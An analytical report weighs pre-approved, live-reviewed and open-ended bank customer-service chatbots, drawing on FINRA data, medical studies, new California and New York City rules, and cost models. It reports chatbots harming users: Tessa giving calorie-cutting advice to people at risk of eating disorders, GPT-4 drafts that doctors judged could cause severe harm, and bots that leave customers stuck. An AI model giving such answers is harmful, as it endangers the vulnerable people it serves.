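FINRA's filing figures for 2023 to 2025 are rare data on how much faulty text gets past a qualified reviewer. A principal had approved each advert, but FINRA's staff found that 24% of those filed before first use and 10% of those filed afterwards were noncompliant.

It would be easy to conclude that firms do worse when they have to file first, but the two groups contain different kinds of firm and advert. New firms must file widely distributed material in advance for a year. They made 1,295 of the 4,501 advance filings, and 889 of those, or 69%, were noncompliant. Leaving them out gives

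(0.24 × 4,501 − 889) / (4,501 − 1,295) ≈ 0.06

so only about 6% of the other advance filings were noncompliant, which is lower than the rate for filings after use.

That comparison isn't fair either, because many of the remaining advance filings were fund adverts with rankings or comparisons that the firms had produced themselves. Of these adverts, 13% were noncompliant, compared with about 10% of fund communications filed after use. The rate may be higher because such rankings are harder to present fairly.

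"Noncompliant" covers technical violations as well as substantive ones, and FINRA doesn't report how many of each there were. Its staff commonly raise concerns about misleading language, inadequate risk disclosure and the way investment performance is presented. Any of these could lead a customer to lose money, but an advert can break the rules without containing a false sentence.

Neither percentage is a chatbot's error rate, because FINRA counts each advert once, however many people saw it, while a chatbot's error rate depends on how often it sends each reply. The sample includes only filings that the rules require, and a few large firms dominate it. The 593 firms averaged 299 filings each, but half made eight or fewer.

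Nobody counted the drafts that principals rejected, so the figures cannot distinguish a careful principal from a careless one. Suppose 25 of a firm's 100 drafts break the rules and the principal stops 17, about two-thirds of them. Eight of the 83 published drafts are then faulty, or about 10%. If 11 of another firm's 100 drafts break the rules and the principal stops only one, ten of the 99 published drafts are faulty, which is also about 10%.

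Principals at the new firms had approved all 1,295 filings, yet more than two-thirds of the filings broke the rules. The effectiveness of approval seems to depend heavily on how well the approver knows the rules, and a bank's staff may be in a similar position when they approve their first few hundred chatbot replies.

A second check can also be slow. Firms generally have ten business days after first use to file, and in 2025 FINRA's staff took another 15 on average to review a filing. A faulty advert could therefore run for five weeks before the firm heard about the fault. A popular chatbot reply would reach thousands of customers in that time.

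### Doctors who checked AI drafts

Planting errors in drafts is a better way to measure what a reviewer misses. Joshua Biro and colleagues did this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty US primary care doctors answered 18 messages from invented patients, each with a draft reply that appeared to come from an AI. Four of the drafts contained errors that could harm a patient.

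The 20 doctors were checking text in their own field, but they missed about two-thirds of the errors. Each of the four errors got past 13 to 15 of them, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited.

Twenty doctors and four errors are a small sample for estimating an exact percentage. The patients were also imaginary, and doctors might read more carefully when a real person could be harmed. But the doctors in the simulation had no other patients waiting, so they may equally have been more attentive than usual.

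An earlier study, published by Shan Chen and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, suggests how harmful such errors could be. Six cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's draft answers to questions from invented patients and judged 58% fit to send unedited. But they judged that about 7% could have caused severe harm if left unchanged, and that one could have led to a death. The danger came mostly from drafts that did not reflect how urgent the patient's problem was.

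The same doctors also answered questions without help and wrote much shorter replies. When they started from a draft, their final replies were closer in length and content to the draft than to what they wrote by themselves. A reviewer who begins with the model's answer may therefore fix its sentences without asking whether a different answer would be better.

Reviewers might pay less attention when drafts are better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with the help of an AI. Those given a more accurate AI put in less effort and made worse assessments than those given a less accurate one. Rarity itself also makes errors harder to catch. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

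Four of the 18 drafts in Biro's simulation contained errors, which is a fairly high rate. If 2% of the example bank's 400,000 monthly drafts are wrong and its employees miss two-thirds of those, about 5,300 wrong replies will reach customers each month. The employees might do worse than the doctors because only one draft in 50 would be wrong, or they might do better because a refund deadline is easier to check than a diagnosis.

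Pre-approval gives reviewers more time, because they check each reply once instead of every time the chatbot sends it. The bank can also afford several readers. If three people each miss two-thirds of errors independently, all three miss

(2/3)^3 ≈ 0.30

or 30% of them. In practice they will do somewhat worse than that, since they probably share some assumptions and each may trust the others to have read the text properly.

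Suppose 14 of the bank's 700 drafts are wrong and the three reviewers leave four of them uncorrected. If the chatbot sends every reply equally often, those four will produce about 2,300 wrong messages a month, less than half as many as under live approval. Each mistake will reach hundreds of customers, so somebody is likely to complain soon.

### When approved text goes out of date

Suppose the example bank shortens the refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates its fee page, but forgets to update the chatbot's reply. The chatbot then keeps sending the approved reply, which is now wrong.

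How many replies are out of date depends on how often staff recheck them. Take a library of 10,000 answers, the size of Bank of America's Ask Merrill, and suppose the facts behind 1,000 of them change each year. If staff check everything once a year and nothing in between, each outdated answer stays wrong for six months on average. At any moment about

1,000 × 0.5 = 500

answers are wrong, or 5% of the library. Checking every three months reduces this to 125. Ask Merrill's staff also update some answers between the annual checks, so the real library should do better than the yearly schedule suggests.

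It is more efficient to record which policy each reply depends on. When someone changes the refund policy, the software lists the replies that mention it, and the chatbot stops sending them until a person has checked them. Templates that take the deadline directly from the bank's records need even less attention. But neither method helps if an employee starts applying the policy differently and nobody changes the document.

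Bank of America says it has updated Erica more than 75,000 times since its launch, or nearly 30 times a day. The bank doesn't report how many of these updates changed the wording of a reply and how many improved Erica's understanding of questions. Still, even a set of about 700 approved replies seems to need constant work.

Open-ended chatbots have the same problem when they retrieve old pages. A bank can correct many of their answers at once by fixing one page, but with approved text it may have to find and edit each reply that repeats the fact. However, it can search a fixed library for "30 days" and be sure it has seen every reply that uses those words.

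### What Erica's 98% and CashPro Chat's 43% measure

Bank of America says that more than 98% of Erica's users find the information they need. This is a share of users, so it doesn't measure coverage, which is the share of questions answered. The bank doesn't explain its method, so the figure could come from a survey, from customers' clicks, or from counting everyone who didn't ask for a person.

The choice between users and questions makes a big difference. Suppose each user asks five questions, and each question has the same independent chance *p* of getting the right answer. If the bank counts a user as successful after one right answer, a rate of 98% requires

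1 − (1 − *p*)^5 = 0.98

*p* ≈ 0.54

so Erica would need to answer only 54% of questions correctly. If the bank counts only users whose five questions all get the right answer, Erica would need to answer 99.6% correctly. The published figure fits both.

Some of those users may not have asked anything, since most visits to Erica are to look at notifications and insights. Others may have found information without solving their problem. For example, a customer may find the correct procedure for disputing a payment and still fail to get the money back.

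American Banker's figure of about 43% for CashPro Chat, the bank's chatbot for corporate clients, is a containment rate. It is not directly comparable with the 98% because it is a share of enquiries rather than users. The clients' needs also differ. A company's finance team may need somebody to trace a large international payment, whereas consumers often want an account number or a list of recent transactions.

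The other 57% of enquiries aren't all gaps in the approved replies. Some clients may ask for a person immediately, and others may need an action that the chatbot isn't allowed to take. Take two chatbots that each receive 100 enquiries and contain 43:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 40 | 25 |
| Customer gave up | 3 | 18 |
| Passed on because no reply fitted | 57 | 17 |
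| Passed on although a correct reply existed | 0 | 40 |

Chatbot A's replies cover at least 40% of the enquiries, and chatbot B's cover at least 65%. B has the better library, but it chooses replies from it so poorly that it helps fewer people than A. The containment rate is the same for both and does not show that 18 people gave up on B.

The bank could measure coverage directly by drawing 400 real questions at random and having someone who knows its policies look for a correct approved reply to each. If that person finds one for 340 of the questions, coverage is 85%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. The sample should include questions from customers who gave up, and the bank should separate questions that have no correct approved reply from those where the chatbot picked the wrong reply.

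Adding replies helps less and less, because the common topics come first. Suppose there are 10,000 possible topics and the tenth most common comes up a tenth as often as the most common, the hundredth a hundredth as often, and so on. The *N* most common topics then cover a share of questions equal to

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

A library of 200 topics, about the size of the early Erica, would cover 60% of questions. With 700 topics the share is 73%, and doubling the library to 1,400 adds only seven points. Bank of America seems to do better, since Jorge Camargo says that its 700 or so intents cover nearly everything customers ask. A bank can plot the same curve from its own logs before deciding how many replies to write.

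### Tessa and other comparisons of scripted and generative chatbots

A fair test would randomly assign a company's customers to approved or open-ended replies based on the same policies, then count how many got a right answer, a wrong one or none. Nobody seems to have published such a trial in customer service. The closest evidence comes from mental health, where Woebot's makers compared their scripted chatbot with a generative version in 2025. About 160 adults each used one of the two for two weeks. The groups were similarly satisfied, and nobody had a serious adverse event. But the generative group had only about 80 people, so by the rule of three, the result is consistent with a serious harm that affects up to one user in 27.

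A chatbot called Tessa changed from scripted to partly generative replies, though not as part of an experiment. Psychologists designed it to help prevent eating disorders and wrote its scripted replies. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk, those who used Tessa became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, then offered it to the public.

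In May 2023, shortly before NEDA closed its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted screenshots of Tessa's advice. The advice included losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA then switched the chatbot off.

The most likely source of the dieting advice is a question-and-answer feature using generative AI, although some accounts treat the incident as a failure of a scripted chatbot. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, told the broadcaster NPR that it had added the feature in a 2022 upgrade. Whether NEDA consented is still in dispute. Cass said NEDA's contract allowed the change, but NEDA's chief executive replied that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would never have agreed.

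The scripted Tessa had also made mistakes. Its developers reported a conversation in which it asked a user to name some positive qualities. The user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa congratulated them on recognising their great qualities. Experts had approved that reply for users who answered with positive qualities. The reply was cruel in this conversation, but less likely than a calorie target to teach somebody a harmful habit.

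Tessa is a single case, so it can't show which design makes more mistakes, but it does show that an organisation can believe its chatbot sends only approved replies when it no longer does. The example bank could guard against this with a simple program that compares every outgoing message with the approved list and blocks any that doesn't match. The program should run on the bank's own systems so that a supplier can't remove it in an upgrade.

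### When no answer is worse than a wrong one

When a chatbot leaves a question unanswered, many customers will phone, which takes time, and some will give up, but supporters of pre-approval tend to treat the unanswered question as harmless because the customer can call. Brinsa's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026) quotes a public comment to New York City in which someone described yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message about a prescription, not to speak to a person. They wrote that they would rather sit in traffic for three hours in the heat.

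Whether an approved set is better than open-ended replies depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an approved set gives three wrong answers and leaves 15 unanswered, while an open-ended chatbot gives six wrong answers and leaves five unanswered. The approved set avoids three wrong answers at the price of ten extra unanswered questions. It does less harm only if a wrong answer is more than

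10 / 3 ≈ 3.3

times as harmful as no answer.

For the fee refund, the approved set is probably better. If one customer in ten gives up after getting no answer, the average loss is $9.50. If half of those who read a wrong deadline miss the real one, the average loss is $47.50, five times as much. The ratio could easily fall below three for a question about branch opening hours, because a customer who gets no answer may make the same wasted trip as one who gets a wrong answer.

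A chatbot's failure to answer can cost a customer a lot of money when there is a deadline. Under US law, a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the loss is generally liable for at most $50 of the thief's spending. After that, the limit can rise to $500. A customer who spent those two days trying to report the theft through a chatbot could argue that the attempt counts as notice, but would first have to convince the bank.

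Chatbots may do worst on the questions where people most need help. New York City, according to Brinsa, cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. The survey is old, and its percentages don't separate wrong answers from missing ones. But a bank that measures only its overall coverage could easily overlook poor results on disputes, because they are a small share of all questions.

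### The right to reach a person

From 1 January 2027, a new California law, AB 1609 (*Customer service chatbots*), will require large companies to give their Californian customers a way to exit a chatbot. The law arose from complaints that legislators heard everywhere. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the bill, says of generative AI chatbots that "everybody hates them". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's more balanced *Customer service chatbots* (2026) credits chatbots with answering routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour, but warns that endless loops are especially harmful to people with disputed transactions, debts or health problems.

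The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During regular business hours, customers must be able to ask for an employee through an ordinary request or a menu choice. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once an employee answers, the company must try to keep any further wait below 15 minutes and the total below an hour. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) gives the full text and earlier drafts, one of which allowed only five minutes.

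These duties apply whether the chatbot uses approved replies or writes its own, and they also cover telephone service. They should make an unanswered question less harmful in California, which strengthens the case for a limited set of approved replies there. But the right to reach a person applies only during regular hours, and the law's examples of these come to 50 or 56 hours a week, about a third of the time. If the example bank's call centre closes at weekends, a customer who notices a double charge on Friday evening may have no right to a person until Monday.

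A company doesn't break the law just by taking 16 minutes. It satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to comply, and the law excuses it during emergencies and computer outages. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts hospitals and credit reporting agencies, among others, although people who contact them often urgently need to reach a person.

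In an April 2026 letter about an earlier version of the law, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the time limits would rush employees into errors and put customers' data at risk. The concern is reasonable, since an employee with a queue to clear may skip an identity check. The final law partly addresses it by letting companies offer an appointment instead, though this does little for someone whose card a thief is already using.

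On 20 October 2026 New York City's consumer protection agency proposed a rule that would go further and apply to any company doing business in the city, whatever its size. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that companies would have to disclose that a system is automated, offer customers the option of a person and help them in a "reasonable and timely manner". Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation. The agency scheduled a hearing for 19 November and had not set a starting date.

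The proposal covers the quality of answers as well as access to people. A company would break the rule if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent customers to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or false information. A chatbot whose approved replies cover too few questions could break the rule by sending true but useless replies, and an open-ended chatbot could break it by inventing a policy. The rule would also cover old phone menus, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, so a company couldn't avoid it by switching from AI to fixed buttons.

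If a company offered customers no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation, but the company could try to rebut this. When no employee is free or the queue is too long, the company could choose an alternative, such as a contact form, a callback or a voicemail inbox like the pharmacy customer's.

At least once a year, companies would also have to count the automated conversations that solved the customer's problem without a transfer, and those from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would reveal some of the failures that a containment rate doesn't show, but it would miss customers who gave up for good and include some who came back about something else.

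Reaching a person also helps little if that person has no authority to act. If the example bank's employee can't refund a fee or reverse a payment, the customer waits 15 minutes and gets the same answer the chatbot gave.

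## What each form of control costs

Handing a customer to an employee costs money, and so does every way of checking a chatbot's replies. The example bank sends 400,000 replies a month, and the time its staff spend reading them depends mainly on when they read them. The times per reply in this table are assumptions.

| Control | Calculation | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 700 replies in advance | 700 × 1 hour | 700 hours, once |
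| Check every reply before it goes out | 400,000 × 30 seconds | About 3,300 hours a month |
| Review a 1% sample afterwards | 4,000 × 2 minutes | About 133 hours a month |

Live approval uses 700 hours of work in about six days, while sampling takes five months to use as many. The table leaves out most of the work that pre-approval requires, so this comparison makes pre-approval look less demanding than it is. Somebody has to write the 700 replies and keep revising them, and employees have to help the customers whose questions the replies don't cover.

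Thirty seconds is also not much time to approve a reply live. Reading a 50-word draft takes about 12 seconds, which leaves 18 seconds to check the conversation, the policy and the account record. If live reviewers took two minutes per reply, like the people who read the sample, they would need 13,300 hours a month.

### Is one hour per reply realistic?

The nearest official estimate is for investment adverts. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Advertisements; Compensation for Solicitations* (2019) proposed that investment advisers approve adverts before using them, which the SEC expected to take 1.5 staff-hours for each new advert and half an hour for each updated one. The SEC also estimated that outside lawyers would cost $4,000 a year at a firm that advertises little and $20,000 at one that advertises heavily. At 1.5 hours each, approving 700 replies would take 1,050 staff-hours.

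These were the SEC's forecasts, and it said it had no specific data on legal costs. The Investment Adviser Association's *Comments on SEC Advertisements and Solicitation Proposal* objected that firms would in practice have to review virtually everything they sent to clients. The SEC left the review requirement out of its final rule.

Reviewing updates may take longer than the first round of approval. Bank of America made 75,000 updates to Erica in about seven years, or roughly 890 a month. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 450 hours a month, more than three times as long as reading the example bank's sample. But if only one in ten changed the wording of a reply, the review would take about 45 hours a month.

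### What an hour or an enquiry costs

In a Federal Register notice, the SEC valued a compliance manager's time at $372 an hour, a compliance attorney's at $440 and a clerk's at $75 to $84. These rates are far above what the employees earn. In its 2019 estimates, the SEC multiplied compliance staff's wages by 5.35 to cover bonuses, benefits and overheads.

Most published cost figures for customer service come from companies with something to sell. The vendor Entagl quotes an outsourcing company's 2026 figures for North America: $9 to $16 for a phone call, $5 to $9 for a live chat with an employee, and 10 to 60 cents for an enquiry that software resolves. CallSphere, another vendor, gives about $6 for an employee and 50 cents for a chatbot in its blog post *Cost-Per-Resolution*.

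The figures for employees are at least plausible. Advisers at the UK's tax authority took an average of 13 minutes and 48 seconds to handle a call in 2022–23, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC* (2024). At an assumed $40 an hour, each call costs $9.20 in adviser time. Customers and their agents spent 7 million hours waiting to speak to an adviser that year, while advisers spent 4.7 million hours on the calls, so a handoff can take more of the customer's time than the organisation's.

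The figures for chatbots can mislead, because a cheap conversation that fails often leads to an expensive one. If a chat costs 50 cents and 15% of customers then need a $7 handoff, the average cost is

$0.50 + 0.15 × $7 = $1.55

Automated replies may also become more expensive. Gartner (2026) predicts that resolving an enquiry with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore employees cost. It expects this because data centres will cost more, AI vendors will stop subsidising their prices, and harder enquiries will need more computing and more expensive staff. CMSWire's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service* notes that this forecast is about fully automated service and doesn't mean that AI costs more than employees today. Gartner also expects rules that guarantee access to a person, like California's, to increase the work that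 employees handle by 30% by 2028, which would make handoffs a bigger expense in every design.

### How long approval takes

Most of the data on internal approval is about drug companies, but it comes mainly from vendors of review software, whose figures differ. Vodori's *Why every life science company should benchmark their medical legal regulatory review* gives an average of 14.8 days per job in 2025, including 7.6 days in review. Veeva's *Building the Future of MLR with AI* (2025) gives a worldwide average of 21 days, plus 5 to 150 days of preparation. Salesforce's *From Static Content to Living Compliance* gives an average review cycle of 50 to 60 days.

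The vendors may be timing different things. In an older report, Veeva counts "days to approval" from when somebody uploads or creates the document, and "days in review" from when it first goes to reviewers. Both include time in a queue, so neither measures hours worked. Some of the delay comes from sending drafts back. Vodori reports that legal reviewers approved only 55.7% of items in the first round.

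Gottlieb and Overton (2024), in *Medical promotional review*, surveyed 42 drug and device companies and asked about working hours. About 30% of the medical reviewers who also had other duties spent more than ten hours a week on promotional material. The survey didn't cover how many items these reviewers handled, so the time per item is unknown. The 42 respondents were only 7.6% of the companies contacted, and Gottlieb and Overton both work for a company that sells review services.

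Comparable figures for banks and brokers are hard to find. FINRA took 17 business days on average in 2025 to review material that firms filed before use, down from 40 in 2023. Half of these reviews took 13 days or less. These figures don't include the time firms took to approve the material themselves.

Waiting for a reply to be approved can cost more than the review itself. Suppose the example bank launches a card, 2,000 customers a month ask about its fee, and the new reply takes 15 days to approve. About 1,000 customers need a handoff in the meantime, which costs $7,000 at $7 each, while the approver's hour costs about $400. The bank can avoid nearly all of the handoff cost by approving the reply before it launches the card, but it can't do that for a data breach or a sudden outage.

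### The example bank's monthly bill

The full comparison needs many more assumptions:

- Customer service employees cost $40 an hour, writers and testers $80, and compliance approvers $400.
- An approved reply takes two hours to write and one to approve. The bank spreads this cost over three years, along with $360,000 for connecting the chatbot to its data.
- The bank updates 70 approved replies a month, which takes a writer and an approver half an hour each. The other two designs need a writer to update 70 pages of documents instead, at half an hour a page.
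- With open-ended replies, staff read the sample of 4,000 replies and judge 3,000 test replies each month, at two minutes each. The other designs need a sample of only 400.
- Running the models costs 5 cents a conversation if they choose approved replies, 10 cents if they draft for an employee, and 20 cents if they write replies and check them with guardrails.
- Each conversation contains one main question. The approved set leaves 15,000 of the 100,000 unanswered and the open-ended chatbot leaves 5,000. Under live approval, employees answer those 5,000 themselves. Each of these questions costs $7.

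| Monthly cost | Approved replies | Live approval | Open-ended replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and approving the first 700 replies | $10,900 | – | – |
| Updates | $16,800 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Checking every draft | – | $133,300 | – |
| Tests and samples | $1,100 | $1,100 | $18,700 |
| Models and guardrails | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Connecting data | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Questions passed to employees | $105,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
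| **Total before errors** | **$148,800** | **$192,200** | **$86,500** |

The biggest expense of the approved set is handing off the questions the approved replies don't cover, which costs nearly ten times as much as writing and approving the first 700 replies. Without the handoffs, approved and open-ended replies both cost a little over 50 cents per answered question, within the range Entagl quotes. If the open-ended chatbot cost $3 per answered question, as Gartner predicts for 2030, its monthly total before the cost of errors would be about $320,000.

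The cost of connecting data is the least certain. Emmett Higdon, an analyst at Javelin Strategy and Research, told American Banker that Bank of America had probably spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on the data integration behind Erica. The bank wouldn't say what Erica costs. If the integration cost $300 million, Bank of America would have spent 10 cents on it for each of the 3 billion interactions the bank had counted by August 2025. The example bank has 3.6 million conversations in three years, so the same project would cost it $83 per conversation.

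The table also leaves out record-keeping. Arroyave told FINRA that its economic assessment focuses on principals' review time and understates the total cost of compliance, because firms also have to capture messages from every platform their staff use. FINRA does expect firms to spend money on the procedures, training and surveillance in its proposal.

The bank could reduce handoffs by approving more replies. If topics become rarer as the earlier example assumed, about 15 customers a month ask about the 700th most common one. An approved reply for that topic saves about $102 a month in handoffs and costs about $40 a month, including updates. The saving shrinks with each further topic and no longer covers the cost after about 1,800 replies. Drug companies may well approve more sales material than is worth the cost, since Veeva says field staff rarely or never use 77% of approved content.

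### When each design is cheapest

The bank should choose the design with the lowest total of three costs:

cost of control + (wrong answers × loss per wrong answer) + (unanswered questions × cost of each)

The table already includes the first and the third. For the second, suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that the pre-approved replies give 3,000 wrong answers a month and the open-ended chatbot gives 6,000. Under live approval, employees catch two-thirds of the 6,000 errors and miss 2,000. The loss per wrong answer includes the customer's loss and the cost of correcting the mistake.

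| Average loss per wrong answer | Approved replies | Live approval | Open-ended replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $163,800 | $202,200 | **$116,500** |
| $30 | **$238,800** | $252,200 | $266,500 |
| $100 | $448,800 | **$392,200** | $686,500 |

Open-ended replies are cheapest if a wrong answer costs less than about $21 on average. Pre-approved replies are cheapest between $21 and $43, and live approval is cheapest above that. These thresholds depend on the assumptions, including the share of errors that employees catch. If employees missed two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did, live approval would never be cheapest, because it would cost more than pre-approved replies and let more errors through.

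The example bank would gain less from cheaper approval than from halving the number of unanswered questions. Veeva's *Modernize MLR with AI* (2026) sets a target for the vendor's own product of removing 70% of manual review work within three to five years. If the bank achieved this, approved replies would become cheaper than open-ended ones once a wrong answer cost more than $16, instead of $21. Halving the number of unanswered questions would lower that threshold to about $3.

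The comparison so far assumes that everyone who gets no answer goes on to an employee. In the earlier fee-refund example, one in ten of them gives up instead and loses $95, and a wrong answer costs $47.50 on average. The monthly totals are then about $423,000 for approved replies, $416,000 for open-ended ones and $287,000 for live approval. Customers still lose about $47,500 a month less with approved replies than with open-ended ones, but the bank spends $55,300 more on control and handoffs.

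The bank pays for control and handoffs, but customers bear most of the loss from an error unless they complain. A bank that counts only its own spending will therefore choose open-ended replies too often.

Bad answers also cost the bank later. In a September survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If the other 73% each take two later questions to an employee at $7 each, a bad experience costs the bank about $10 more on average. This would add most to the cost of approved replies if customers counted an unanswered question as a bad experience, since 18,000 people a month would get a wrong answer or none, against 11,000 with open-ended replies. But customers may not mind a chatbot that says it can't help and quickly finds somebody who can. Gartner advises companies to put "reliability over reach" and start with issues the chatbot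 can resolve consistently.

### Why the average loss can mislead

Suppose a wrong answer costs $5 on 95% of the bank's questions and $300 on the other 5%, which are about stolen cards and disputed payments. The average is

0.95 × $5 + 0.05 × $300 = $19.75

This is just under $21, so the rule favours open-ended replies for everything. But the 5,000 risky questions produce 300 wrong answers a month, which cost $90,000. Having employees check every draft in those conversations would take 167 hours and cost about $6,700. Catching two-thirds of the errors would prevent $60,000 of losses, and catching only a third would still prevent $30,000. The bank should therefore apply the rule to each topic separately, provided it can recognise the risky questions when they arrive.

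Very rare losses are harder to deal with because they may not appear in the bank's records at all. Suppose that each month there is a one in 400 chance that the open-ended chatbot starts recommending an unsuitable investment, and that this would cost the bank $20 million in compensation and fines. The expected loss is

$20,000,000 / 400 = $50,000 a month

If other wrong answers cost $5 each, this raises the total for open-ended replies from $116,500 to $166,500, slightly more than the $163,800 for approved ones. But there is a 91% chance that three years of records would include no such failure, in which case the bank would still believe that its wrong answers cost $5 each.

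Those records couldn't settle the choice anyway, because it depends on the monthly chance of a failure, which the bank can't measure. By the rule of three, 36 months without a failure show only that this chance is below about one in 12. If the true chance is one in 4,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a month and open-ended replies are still much cheaper.

Limiting a loss is often easier than estimating its probability. If the bank's payment system limits the chatbot's total refunds to $50,000 a day, the bank can lose no more than that each day from refunds the chatbot shouldn't have made. The limit doesn't protect a customer who gets the wrong deadline for disputing a stolen payment from the chatbot, so the bank still needs an approved reply or an employee to answer that question.
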